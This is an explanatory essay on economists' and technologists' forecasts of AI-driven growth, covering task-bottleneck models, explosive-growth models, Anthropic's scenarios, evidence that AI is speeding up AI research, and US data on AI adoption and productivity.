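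The 2023 figures illustrate a bottleneck, since people do only 19 percent of the tasks on the list but receive 58 percent of income. Jones makes the same point about radiologists, whose numbers and pay have grown since the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton advised in 2016 against training any more of them. Software can read scans, but the other parts of the job became more valuable.

The measurement's weakness is that its automation rate comes from ChatGPT. Jones and Tonetti themselves call this step "heroic," and when they halve the rate, the minimum gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. Their instructions to ChatGPT also limited the lists to tasks that existed 75 years ago, which leaves out work such as repairing computers. They argue that new ways of doing an old task have the same effect as better machines or workers. This is reasonable for plowing, but less clearly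 so for work with no counterpart in 1950.

### The simulated futures

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to their model. Firms spend part of their output on finding ideas, which improve machines much more than they improve people. Better machines then take over more tasks in both production and research, raising output and allowing firms to fund more research. This feedback loop is slowed because ideas get harder to find and because people, who improve by only half a percent a year, still do some of the tasks.

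The model has three possible outcomes. If machines eventually do every task, growth becomes explosive. If 3 percent of tasks always need people, growth speeds up for a long time and then falls toward half a percent. In the middle case, the human share of tasks keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. The three paths look the same for about 75 years if machines improve as they have in American business since 1950. In *Past Automation and Future AI*, a summary of a talk the two economists gave in February, Balsinde (2026) describes this as explosive growth "with a 75-year delay."

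The March version added a simulation in which every machine in the economy improves as fast as those in the computer industry. The table compares successive versions from 2026.

| Version | Past pace: income above trend in 2040 | Past pace: income above trend in 2060 | Computer-industry pace: growth in 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January draft | 4% | 19% | not simulated |
| March draft | 3% | 13% | 9.6% |
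| May slides | 4% | 15% | 13.0% |

If machines improve at the pace of the computer industry, full automation makes income infinite before 2060 in the simulation, so growth passes 20 percent a year, and every other finite rate, before then. The paper that economists cite for slow growth therefore also contains a simulation of explosive growth within 35 years. The fast and slow simulations use the same bottleneck parameter and differ in how quickly machines improve. Even in the slow simulation, growth in the middle case climbs toward 19 percent a year, though it takes a very long time to get there.

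That last figure is sensitive to Φ, the paper's measure of how strongly the loop feeds itself. With population growing by 1 percent a year, long-run growth is Φ ÷ (1 − Φ) percent. Jones and Tonetti get a Φ of 0.95, which gives 19 percent. A Φ of 0.90 would give 9 percent, 0.97 would give 32 percent, and anything above 1 would make growth explosive. The forecasts for the next few decades are much less sensitive to Φ, because the loop takes effect slowly when Φ is near 1.

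The fast simulation starts in 2020 with income per person already growing by 4.2 percent a year, which did not happen. Jones and Tonetti treat the two simulations as extremes and expect a mixture of both. Jones calls his perspective "inherently speculative" and likely to prove wrong in many respects, in a passage from the journal article that Kling (2026) quotes in *AI links, 8/21/2026*.

### Coey's critique

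Dominic Coey published his critique on March 11, when only the January draft existed. He thinks that the paper describes past automation well but contains nothing specific to AI, and that a growth economist ten years ago would have recognized every part of it. He proposes several changes to the model that would make it predict faster growth.

In the model, each new idea improves machines at every task in the same proportion. Coey argues that firms would instead aim their research at the bottlenecks, because that research would be the most profitable. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) supports this with a model in which machines improve at a task by gathering data on it. If tasks are complements, firms put extra capital into the tasks with the least data, and automation spreads until machines do every task.

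The best reply is that inventors have always had this incentive to remove the most expensive bottlenecks. Jones and Tonetti assume that firms automated the tasks with the highest labor costs first, yet firms still automated only about 2 percent of the remaining tasks a year. That measured pace already reflects some 70 years of such attempts. For Coey's point to hold, AI would have to make these attempts more successful as well as increase the incentive to try.

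Coey also suggests adding "digital workers" as an input that grows with investment. But machines in the model already replace people perfectly at any task they can do, and firms can already buy more of them, so digital workers would speed up growth only if they could do tasks that the model reserves for people. In that case, the disagreement is about what AI can do.

He has a stronger case when he questions whether AI will leave research itself unchanged. Jones and Tonetti assume that each time the stock of ideas doubles, the same research spending yields a quarter as many new ones. AI that searches old work well might make that decline less steep. If a doubling only halved the yield, Φ would rise to about 1.4 and growth would eventually explode. But by the paper's rough formula for the waiting time, an economy that starts at 2 percent growth would take more than a century to reach that point.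 If ideas stopped getting harder to find altogether, the wait would drop to about 27 years. In this model, a modest improvement in research therefore changes growth in the distant future but not much before 2050, while a drastic one changes both.

His objection that AI can improve AI is the hardest to answer. The model has a single stock of ideas, so a better training method for AI counts the same as a better plow. The March simulation with fast machines gives some idea of the possible effect, but it takes the machines' speed as given. A defender of weak links can reply that AI research has bottlenecks too, since researchers must test their ideas on expensive chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) used data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how well research labor can replace computing power. When its model accounts for the growing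 size of the experiments that matter, the estimate of σ is near zero, which means that adding researchers without adding chips achieves almost nothing. The result depends heavily on that choice of model, and the paper treats the question as open.

Coey also suggests that people and machines often do a task together. A nurse with an AI assistant may see more patients, which eases the bottleneck without replacing anyone. Jones and Tonetti would divide the nurse's work into smaller tasks and count some of them as automated. That works in theory, but they rely on "introspection" for their figure for how fast people improve at the remaining tasks.

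Coey concedes that it is far easier to propose extensions than to build them. "It takes a model to beat a model," he writes.

### Whether σ carries over from past machines

Jones and Tonetti base their σ of 0.3 on studies of how easily firms replace labor with capital in general. A review of many such studies found 0.3, and two recent papers found 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these estimates as upper limits because firms also give machines new tasks when machines get cheaper, which makes labor and capital look easier to substitute for each other than tasks are.

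The evidence is less settled than this suggests. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) cites a well-known study that found a value above one, and warns that the figure for a whole economy may differ a lot from that for a firm or an industry. All the estimates also come from ordinary changes in cost. What firms do when machines become 20 percent cheaper is weak evidence of what they would do if machines cost nothing, which is the case the formula describes.

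Still, σ describes how tasks fit together, and it need not change because a different kind of machine does them. A house needs both wiring and a roof whether a person or a robot installs them. Past values of σ are therefore a reasonable starting point for a given product made in a given way. The pace at which machines take over tasks depends directly on what the machines can do, so critics who say that AI is unlike earlier machines have a better case against the automation rate of 2 percent a year than against the σ of 0.3.

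But σ is likely to rise as products and methods change. If a clinic's software reads every scan but a doctor must check each result, the doctor's hours limit the number of patients. Sending the doctor only unclear cases would ease this bottleneck, even if the doctor worked no faster. *AI and jobs* criticizes standard models for treating substitution as a fixed technical property when it partly depends on how people organize work. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) uses one constant number for how human and AI labor combine, but acknowledges that the real pattern is probably richer and will change over time. Estimating how long firms take to reorganize requires data on adoption.

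Bottlenecks can also look more severe when a job is only partly automated. The economist Philip Trammell, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity* (2026), considers a programmer who splits the day between writing code and debugging it. If debugging takes twice as long when somebody else wrote the code, an AI that writes all of it saves no time. Once AI can debug as well, the programmer's whole day is free. In *Workflows and Automation*, Trammell shows that this can happen when doing one task makes a worker much better at related ones. Automating the first few tasks in such a group adds little or nothing, and automating the rest adds more, so an economist who measured AI's effect partway through would underestimate its later effect.

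### Work that people want from people

Some work may stay human because customers want it that way. Jones notes that chess is more popular than ever even though a phone can beat the champion Magnus Carlsen, and says that he wants to watch Lionel Messi, not a robot, play soccer. If people felt that way about enough of what they buy, the Baumol effect would continue even when machines could do everything.

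But a taste for human services would slow growth only after the economy had grown many times larger. Suppose these services take 5 percent of spending today, and everything else becomes 100 times cheaper relative to incomes while the services get no cheaper. With the same kind of production function, if σ is 0.2, real incomes would rise about 26 times and human services would then take 68 percent of spending. If σ is 0.5, incomes would rise about 48 times and the services would take 34 percent. Growth would slow from there, but a few decades of very fast growth could still come first.

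The result depends heavily on the starting share. Few people insist on a human accountant or warehouse worker, but many might insist on a human nurse, teacher or judge. If such work makes up 30 percent of spending, the same calculation gives a rise of only about 4 times at σ = 0.2 and 7 times at σ = 0.5. Nobody knows how people would choose if the alternative were excellent and nearly free. Recorded music replaced most live performance, although audiences still pay a lot for concerts.

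*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that the Baumol effect could also hold down measured GDP growth while physical production grew very quickly. A technologist who counts factories and an economist who uses GDP could then disagree about how fast the same economy is growing.

### Which tasks resist automation

The bottleneck argument applies only if there are tasks that machines cannot do, or that customers won't accept from machines. If AI and robots can do every task at lower cost than people, the share s in the formula is 100 percent and output has no limit at any σ. In Jones and Tonetti's model, production then depends only on machines, which build more machines. Land, energy and raw materials could still run short, and Conversable Economist stresses that AI won't create more of them. These resource limits apply whether or not any human skill is scarce.

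*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) defines a task as a bottleneck if output cannot grow without limit unless the amount of that task, or the value of one more unit of it, also grows without limit. With unlimited computing power, human labor stays essential only if at least one physical bottleneck task is impossible to automate at any cost. If computing power is limited, human labor stays essential even when such a task can be automated, as long as doing so is expensive.

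Weak links also make the last tasks the most valuable to automate. At σ = 0.2, output rises by 19 percent when the tasks that make up the first half of the economy's costs become free, and by a further 78 percent when that share goes from 90 to 99 percent. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu argue in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) that even a steady pace of automation would therefore produce accelerating growth if machines eventually did everything. Economists cite the small early gains to argue that large effects will take time, while technologists cite the large later gains from the same equation to argue for explosive growth.

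Jones and Tonetti name tasks they expect people to keep doing for at least several decades, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. Bayesian Investor, a blog, predicts that AI will outperform people by about 2030 at any of these that economic growth depends on, and expects robots that can do general labor around the same time. On that view, σ hardly matters, because the remaining bottlenecks will be things like energy rather than human work. The blog attributes nearly all of its disagreement with Jones about growth to when such robots will arrive, which his slow simulation implies will be in the 2040s or later.

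Progress on on-screen tasks doesn't settle this. Jones and Tonetti rely on Moravec's paradox, which holds that tasks that are hard for people are easy for machines, and vice versa. A machine can prove theorems long before it can rewire a house. Jones mentions self-driving cars, which have taken more than 20 years to develop since the first successful desert races. But models that learn from data have already shown some skill at folding clothes and similar handwork. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), which takes the possibility of an explosion seriously, acknowledges that there are no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how strongly they would hold back progress.

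Still, disagreement about what machines can do explains only part of the gap between economists and technologists. In the Forecasting Research Institute's rapid scenario, AI and robots can do most mental and physical work by 2030. If that work accounts for 90 percent of the economy's costs, then under the formula output would rise by 78 percent at σ = 0.2 and 168 percent at σ = 0.3, even if nobody who lost a job found another. Over two decades, that is roughly 3 to 5 extra percentage points of growth a year. The economists in that survey forecast total growth of only 3.5 percent for the late 2040s. Weak links alone can't explain a forecast that low unless people refuse to buy much of what machines can make. The economists must also have expected firms to adopt the machines slowly, or doubted that the machines would be as good as the scenario described.

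## Models in which AI makes growth explode, and what they assume

Standard growth theory allows an economy to grow by 10 percent a year, or even by 100 percent. Moll and Imas consider double-digit growth extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, yet they can produce explosive growth with a modified undergraduate growth model and a few harmless-looking parameter values. Technologists' forecasts of explosive growth are therefore consistent with economic theory, but they assume that machines can replace people in almost all production, that AI can do the research behind technical progress, or both.

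### When machines can do all the work

In an ordinary economy, extra machines add less and less unless there are also more people to run them. A bakery with four bakers gains a lot from a second oven and nothing from a twentieth. In the textbook model, if capital receives 40 percent of income, doubling the number of machines and buildings in the United States without adding workers would raise output by only 32 percent.

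If machines could do the bakers' work too, doubling the machines would double output. Economists call this the AK model, after the equation Y = AK, in which Y is output, K is capital and A is a constant. *The limits to explosive growth*, an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, points out that Davidson's projections and those of Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) both draw on this model.

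Growth then depends on how fast machines can produce more machines. A technical note from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, gives the formula:

growth rate = s × q − δ

Here s is the share of output that the country saves and invests, q is what a dollar's worth of machines produces in a year, and δ is depreciation, the share of machines that wears out each year. Suppose the country invests 25 percent of its output, a dollar's worth of machines produces 33 cents a year, and 5 percent of machines wear out each year. Growth is then 3.3 percent a year, even though machines do everything. If the country instead invests 40 percent and a dollar's worth of machines produces 50 cents, with the same depreciation, growth is 15 percent.

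| Share of output invested | q = 0.286 | q = 0.333 | q = 0.5 | q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.1% | 3.3% | 7.5% | 20% |
| 40% | 6.4% | 8.3% | 15% | 35% |
| 60% | 12.1% | 15% | 25% | 55% |

Full automation alone is therefore not enough for double-digit growth. Korinek and colleagues assume that American capital is worth about 3.5 years of output, which makes q about 0.286 today. If q stayed at that level after full automation and the United States invested a quarter of its output, the economy would grow by 2.1 percent a year, about as fast as it does now.

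Technologists have reason to expect a higher q. The data-center chip in Besiroglu's example earns back its price within a year, so its q is at least 1. But chips go out of date quickly. If they last five years, depreciation is closer to 20 percent a year than to 5. With a q of 1, a 25 percent investment share and 20 percent depreciation, an economy whose only capital was such chips would grow by 5 percent a year, rather than the 20 percent it would reach with 5 percent depreciation.

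*The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates the upper limit on growth from American input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. It finds that a fully automated economy could double in about a year without any other technical improvement. The estimate is not a forecast, because it assumes that production shifts to the industries that matter most for building more machines. An economy that also had to supply restaurants, holidays and hospitals would grow more slowly.

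The investment share is just as uncertain. Automation moves income toward owners of capital, who tend to save more of it than workers do. But people who expect to be several times richer in 15 years have less reason to save now. EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* (2026) describes a model by the University of Pennsylvania economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde in which, depending on how saving responds, annual growth is either 11.7%, which is in the range Amodei predicts, or 2.2%, which is roughly the recent American trend.

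### Fast growth before full automation

Growth can speed up long before AI automates every task. According to Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, automating 30 percent of useful tasks may be enough for 20 percent growth in the GATE model, while growth above 30 percent requires automating close to 50 to 70 percent of them. Epoch AI's researchers were surprised to see such large effects so early.

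The pace of automation matters as much as its extent. In one calculation in the previous section, output rose by 138 percent when half of the economy's tasks became free and displaced workers moved to the rest. That amounts to annual growth of 2.9 percent if spread over 30 years, 9 percent over ten years, and 19 percent over five. Erdil and Besiroglu list automating tasks over a short period as a separate cause of explosive growth, alongside the rapid expansion of an AI workforce and the increasing returns that such a workforce could bring.

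By itself, compressing automation into a shorter period produces a surge in growth that ends when the automation is finished. For growth to keep accelerating, technology has to improve faster as output rises.

### When AI does the research

Economists describe research with an equation for the production of ideas. In the form that Korinek and colleagues use, rewritten slightly, it is:

growth rate of A = ν × R^λ × A^(−β)

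A is the level of technology, here measured as TFP, R is research effort and ν is a constant. The exponent λ is 1 if twice the effort gives twice the progress, and less than 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Korinek and colleagues set λ to 1 and take a β of 3.1 from a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom and others. With those values, each time TFP doubles, researchers must put in 8.6 times as much effort to keep it growing at the same rate.

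Suppose AI does all the research, a fixed share of output pays for it, and the human population stays constant. Research effort then grows in line with output. Once investment has caught up, each 1 percent rise in TFP raises output by 1 percent divided by labor's share of income. Growth accelerates if the extra research more than makes up for the growing difficulty, which, with λ equal to 1, means:

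1 ÷ labor's share of income > β

At today's labor share of 60 percent, doubling TFP eventually multiplies output, and with it the research budget, by 3.2. Growth slows down because the budget would have to rise 8.6 times to sustain it. At a labor share of 45 percent the budget rises 4.7 times, which is still too little, and at 30 percent it rises about tenfold and growth accelerates. The threshold is a labor share of about 32 percent. This calculation is rough because it holds the labor share fixed while everything else changes, but it suggests that automating research would not be enough to accelerate growth if people still did most of the other work.

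In a fully automated economy, labor's share of income is zero and any steady technical progress makes growth speed up. If technology improves by 2 percent a year, what a dollar of machines can produce in a year doubles in 35 years, from 33 to 67 cents. With a quarter of output invested, growth would rise over that period from 3.3 percent to nearly 12 percent, and the bigger economy could also pay for more research. Davidson describes this as increasing returns to capital and technology alone. AI could in this way restart the long acceleration in growth that ended when richer families began having fewer children.

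The Foundation for American Innovation objects that research productivity has been falling. The equation already allows for that through β, so the objection succeeds only if ideas get harder to find faster than the research budget grows. Nobody knows whether the β estimate of 3.1, based on human research across the economy, is right for AI. An AI company might also expand its research without waiting for the economy to grow. If it makes its software twice as efficient, it can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips that day.

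In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Chad Jones applied the Baumol effect to research and found that research tasks machines cannot do may also prevent explosive growth. They described conditions in which growth stays steady and capital's share of income stays well below 100 percent even when the production of goods and services is almost fully automated. If the few remaining human tasks are valuable enough, labor's share might never fall to the 32 percent in the illustration above.

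Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine objections, including regulation, production bottlenecks and problems with aligning AI (making it do what people intend), and found that none decisively rules out explosive growth. Their conclusion is still more guarded than the technologists' best-known forecasts. They consider such growth plausible if AI can replace human labor broadly, but write that "high confidence in this claim seems currently unwarranted."

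### Anthropic's three scenarios

Korinek and colleagues get double-digit growth while relying very little on the research loop. Their three scenarios for the United States start from the same estimates for mid-2026 and differ in their assumptions about AI by the start of 2030.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
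| Productivity gain when they use it | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI's work done without a person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for each task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labor's share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Three assumptions separate the extreme scenario from the substantial one. AI can affect 1.7 times as many tasks, people use it for a share of those tasks that is 1.5 times as large, and the productivity gain on them, which the model measures in logarithms, is 1.8 times as large. Multiplied together, these differences make the total productivity gain 4.4 times as large. If people used AI for only 40 percent of the tasks it could affect, as in the substantial scenario, the total gain in the extreme scenario would be about a third smaller.

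In the extreme scenario, GDP grows 15.4 percent in the twelve months before the start of 2030. Growth averages about 10 percent a year from mid-2026, which makes GDP 40 percent higher by the start of 2030. Much of this growth comes from investment, because automation raises the return on capital from 6.5 to 8.3 percent.

According to Anthropic's public guide to the scenarios, the extreme one would probably require AI that improves itself, as well as fast adoption. Anthropic's economists assume larger productivity gains in that scenario rather than simulating self-improvement, and they don't assign probabilities to the three scenarios. Their result shows how such AI would affect growth in an ordinary economic model, but not whether anyone will build it by 2030. Some of the economists who reviewed a draft thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, and more than one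 thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technical progress.

The economists also asked 10,980 American adults what they expected from AI and put the answers into the model. The median result was growth of 5.3 percent in 2030, and the middle half of results fell between 3 and 10 percent. The median respondent expected AI to be able to affect 44 percent of the economy's tasks, not far below the extreme scenario, but expected people to use it for only 40 percent of what it could do.

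### What Moll and Imas think has to go right

Moll and Imas accept the explosion in AI's abilities but argue that double-digit growth also requires five other assumptions to hold. They do not expect all five to hold, so they prefer a baseline of 4 to 5 percent growth.

A list of conditions like this can make an outcome look less likely than it is. If five conditions were independent and each had an 80 percent chance of holding, all five would hold only about a third of the time. But these conditions aren't independent, since AI that could automate research would probably also automate other work sooner. They also aren't all strictly necessary, because the economy in the example above that invests 40 percent of its output grows by 15 percent with no technical progress.

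Their most important condition is fast automation across the whole economy. They argue that adding more AI is not the same as adding a million workers. In the Asterisk debate, Besiroglu gave reasons to expect faster automation this time. AI that could do anything a person can might take over many tasks at once with less disruption than earlier machines, which each took over a small part of production and forced firms to make expensive changes around them. Investment can also expand computing power quickly. Besiroglu estimated that if AI could do 75 percent of tasks, increasing the number of digital workers tenfold might have the same effect as doubling all human inputs.

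Clancy replied that firms have long been able to build as many dock cranes and factory robots as they liked, but growth stayed steady. The estimate for digital workers also depends on how well tasks can replace one another. At Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of 0.3, output would rise by at most 81 percent, however many digital workers there were, if the displaced people did not move to the remaining tasks. If they all moved successfully, output could rise about sevenfold.

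In 2023, Besiroglu expected computing power to go from enough to automate 20 percent of tasks to enough for 90 percent within a few decades, with automation concentrated around the middle of the century. Progress since then may have shortened that timetable, but the original argument does not contradict Moll and Imas, who say nothing about 2080 or 2100.

They also doubt that people would keep spending heavily on whatever AI automates. Customers may want things that depend on messy jobs, human relationships or scarce materials. Diane Coyle, an economist at Cambridge, gives examples in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026). In the mid-nineteenth century, people had to work about three hours to buy an hour of good reading light, and by the late twentieth they had to work less than half a second. Yet electricity generation is now only about 2 percent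 of British GDP, and printing is 0.5 percent. Coyle expects AI's share to shrink in the same way and more of the economy's value to come from human relationships.

These examples explain why an industry stops driving growth after its product has become cheap. They are less useful for judging how fast the economy could grow while prices are still falling, especially if one technology makes most products cheap at about the same time. Electricity replaced candle makers and lamplighters but left most other work to people. Coyle's argument is strongest if people want to spend a large part of their income on other people's time. Scarce materials are a separate problem. The input-output tables behind *The AI Industrial Explosion* don't resolve it, because they record what industries buy now, not what would happen if the economy doubled several times and good ore or sites for power plants ran short.

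Explosive growth also requires that somebody buys the output and that firms invest to produce it. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, an earlier post on Imas's newsletter, discusses the writer Martin Ford's warning that an economy based on mass markets must eventually decline if machines take workers' jobs, because workers are also the customers.

But selling the output creates income. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, total labor income is 0.5 percent higher than it would be without AI, while capital income is 81 percent higher. Demand falls short only if the owners of capital neither spend nor invest that income. In the AK model they invest much of it, so firms that build machines are among the biggest customers. Total pay in knowledge work falls by 31 percent, however, and a sudden drop in those workers' spending might cause a recession before the owners' spending made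 up for it. Korinek and colleagues leave this possibility out of their model.

Investment is the more serious part of this condition. In the extreme scenario, GDP ends up 21 percent above its path without AI if investors respond only weakly to higher returns, and 43 percent above it if they supply as much capital as firms want without demanding a higher return. The version that produces the 15.4 percent figure lies between the two, at 32 percent. Korinek and colleagues assume a fairly strong response from investors because they expect world markets to finance most of the computing power, which companies can install in a year or two.

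Moll and Imas also name AI-driven cyber incidents that destroy economic value. In the growth formula, such damage works like faster depreciation. The economy that invests 40 percent of its output and grows by 15 percent a year would grow by only 10 percent if attacks destroyed another 5 percent of its capital annually. Because its capital is worth two years of output, those losses would equal 10 percent of GDP every year. A single attack of that size would be a disaster, but growth could resume afterwards. Cyber incidents seem more likely to limit growth by making hospitals, banks and power companies reluctant to hand work to AI.

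### Whether AI is speeding up research

The remaining condition is that AI automates research and makes technology improve explosively. Two months after Moll and Imas published their essay, METR released its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. With access to the company's internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speedup to AI's help with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate properly.

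Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October 2026, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company credited its latest model's unusually good results to more computing power and organizational investment. But in an interview published in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at the company, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains. The two companies' results aren't directly comparable, since METR studied well-specified tasks and Google DeepMind used its own index of capabilities.

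METR's finding makes it harder to argue that AI cannot speed up AI research, but it doesn't yet establish that each speedup leads to another. A company that hired many more good engineers might also double its pace once and then continue at the new speed. In an explosion, better models would double the pace again, and each doubling would take less time than the one before.

Faster AI research also has to speed up progress in medicine, energy and manufacturing, where people must test drugs on patients and build new plants. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, the economy's stock of useful ideas grows by 2.02 percent in 2030, compared with 1.67 percent without AI. The 2.02 percent figure is probably a lower bound. But even if AI doubled the growth of ideas throughout the economy, as it may have doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, GDP growth would eventually rise only from 2 percent to about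 3.7 percent. For GDP growth to reach 10 percent through research alone, the stock of ideas would have to grow almost six times as fast as it does now.

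## Evidence on adoption, regulation and measured productivity

Double-digit growth requires firms to adopt AI quickly, and economists often accuse technologists of assuming they will. The evidence so far suggests that people do start using AI quickly, as technologists expect, but that this use is slow to change what an economy produces, as economists argue.

### Electricity and computers

Thomas Edison opened a central power station in New York in 1882. The economic historian Paul David reported in 1990 that electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the power driving American factory machines in 1899, and did not supply more than half until around 1920.

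A steam-powered factory had one engine, which turned long shafts under the ceiling, and belts ran from the shafts to each machine. Many owners simply replaced the engine with one large electric motor. The big gains came later, when owners gave each machine its own motor, which let them arrange machines in the order of the work and build lighter, single-story factories. But owners of factories in good condition had little reason to rebuild them. Manufacturing productivity surged only in the 1920s, and David linked about half of the speedup to the growth in electric motor capacity.

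Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn estimated in 2010 how long 166 countries took to adopt 15 technologies. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. This average is a poor guide to AI in the United States because it includes poor countries and spans two centuries, and countries adopted newer technologies sooner. Comin and Martí Mestieri later found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they adopted new technologies but falling further behind in how heavily they used them.

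Computers also took a long time to raise measured productivity. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Output per hour in American business grew by about 1.5 percent a year from 1973 to 1995 and by nearly 3 percent a year for about a decade after that, then slowed again. Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel of the Federal Reserve attributed about two thirds of the speedup in the late 1990s to making and using computers. In an essay for the Bennett School of Public Policy, Coyle credits broadband with about one percentage point of growth in those years, which is probably too much because few Americans had broadband before 2000.

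According to AI Frontiers, electricity took 40 years to integrate and computers took 20. To show why this matters for the forecasts, the table gives the growth AI would add if it eventually raised output by a given amount and the gain arrived evenly over time.

| Eventual rise in output | Spread over 10 years | Spread over 20 years | Spread over 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.1 points a year | 2.0 points a year | 1.0 point a year |
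| 100% | 7.2 points a year | 3.5 points a year | 1.7 points a year |
| 200% | 11.6 points a year | 5.6 points a year | 2.8 points a year |

At the pace of electrification, even a technology that tripled output would add less than 3 points a year.

### The productivity J-curve

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson attribute part of the delay to an accounting problem. Firms have to redesign jobs, retrain people and write new procedures to get much out of a new technology. This work is an investment, but national accounts mostly leave it out because nobody sells the result.

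Suppose a firm with 100 workers sells $10 million of goods a year. It moves five workers to redesigning its methods, and sales fall to $9.5 million. Measured productivity drops by 5 percent, although the five are making something valuable. When they return to ordinary work under the new methods, the firm sells $11.5 million. Measured productivity has risen 21 percent from its low point, but the new methods are only 15 percent better than the old ones. On a chart, the fall and later rise form a J shape.

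The history of computing fits this account. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) notes, in a review of earlier research, that the computer investments of the 1970s to 1990s raised productivity only where firms also reorganized work, built new skills and decentralized decisions. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that American TFP was 15.9 percent higher than the official figure by the end of 2017 when the hidden investment is counted. Kristina McElheran and colleagues found that American manufacturers that adopted AI before 2021 had a dip in productivity followed by faster growth, but those firms used older kinds of AI.

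People selling AI can use the J-curve to present disappointing productivity statistics as a sign of future gains, but a dip can also mean that the technology isn't worth adopting. The US economy as a whole currently shows no obvious dip in productivity.

### How widely and how deeply people use AI

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. Until November 2025 it asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services." Tabarrok (2026) reports in *AI and Employment* that, under this wording, the share of firms using AI rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to about 10 percent in late 2025. The bureau then broadened the question to any business function, and the figure jumped to about 18 percent. That jump came from the change in wording, so joining the two series would overstate the growth in adoption.

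Use has also grown under the new wording. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17 to 20 percent of firms used AI between December and May, and that 20 to 23 percent expected to use it within six months. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's compilation of the census data, puts the share at 24.6 percent by early October. Willison (2026) calculates in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* that it was about 41 percent among firms with at least 250 employees. The wording changed again on October 19, after a presidential order renamed AI, so the next figures may not be comparable either.

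Surveys of workers give higher numbers. The organizers of the Real-Time Population Survey, which covers Americans aged 18 to 64, summarize it in the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026). The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* gives the survey's figures on hours.

| What the survey measures | Latest figure in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Firms that used AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 24.6% (early October) |
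| The same, firms with 250 or more employees | 40.7% (average of six surveys to early October) |
| Workers who use generative AI for their job | 45% (May) |
| Employed adults who used it for work last week | 39.2% (second quarter) |
| Share of all work hours in which people used it | 6.3% (second quarter) |
| Share of all work hours it saved, by workers' own estimate | 2.2% (second quarter) |

Technologists point out that AI, unlike electricity, needs no new wiring, because people can use it on phones and computers they already own. The data support this for first use, since nearly half of American workers were using generative AI for their jobs three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared. But the comparison with electricity makes AI adoption look more advanced than it is, because a factory motor in 1920 ran all day, whereas many AI users ask a few questions a week.

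Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, compares surveys from late 2025 whose estimates ranged from 18 to 78 percent. The low figure was the share of firms using AI, and the high one was the share of the labor force employed by firms that use it. Allen thinks the main reason for the difference is that large firms use AI more and employ most people. But firm size can explain only part of the gap. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a study of Census Bureau data from about the same time, weighting firms by employment raises the share only from 18 to 32 percent. Most of the remaining gap must come from what the surveys count as use and whom they ask. The 78 percent figure comes from executives, who may feel pressure to say that their firm uses AI.

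Use is also shallow. In the Census Bureau's data, 57 percent of the firms that use AI do so in three or fewer business functions. According to the St. Louis Fed, at least a fifth of the workers in more than 80 percent of occupations use AI, but fewer than 3 percent of tasks are done with AI by more than half of the people who do them. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that the executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

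### What has happened to productivity

US output per hour rose at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). A single quarter is weak evidence. The official estimate for the third quarter of 2025 was 5.2 percent, but output per hour grew 2.1 percent over the following year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

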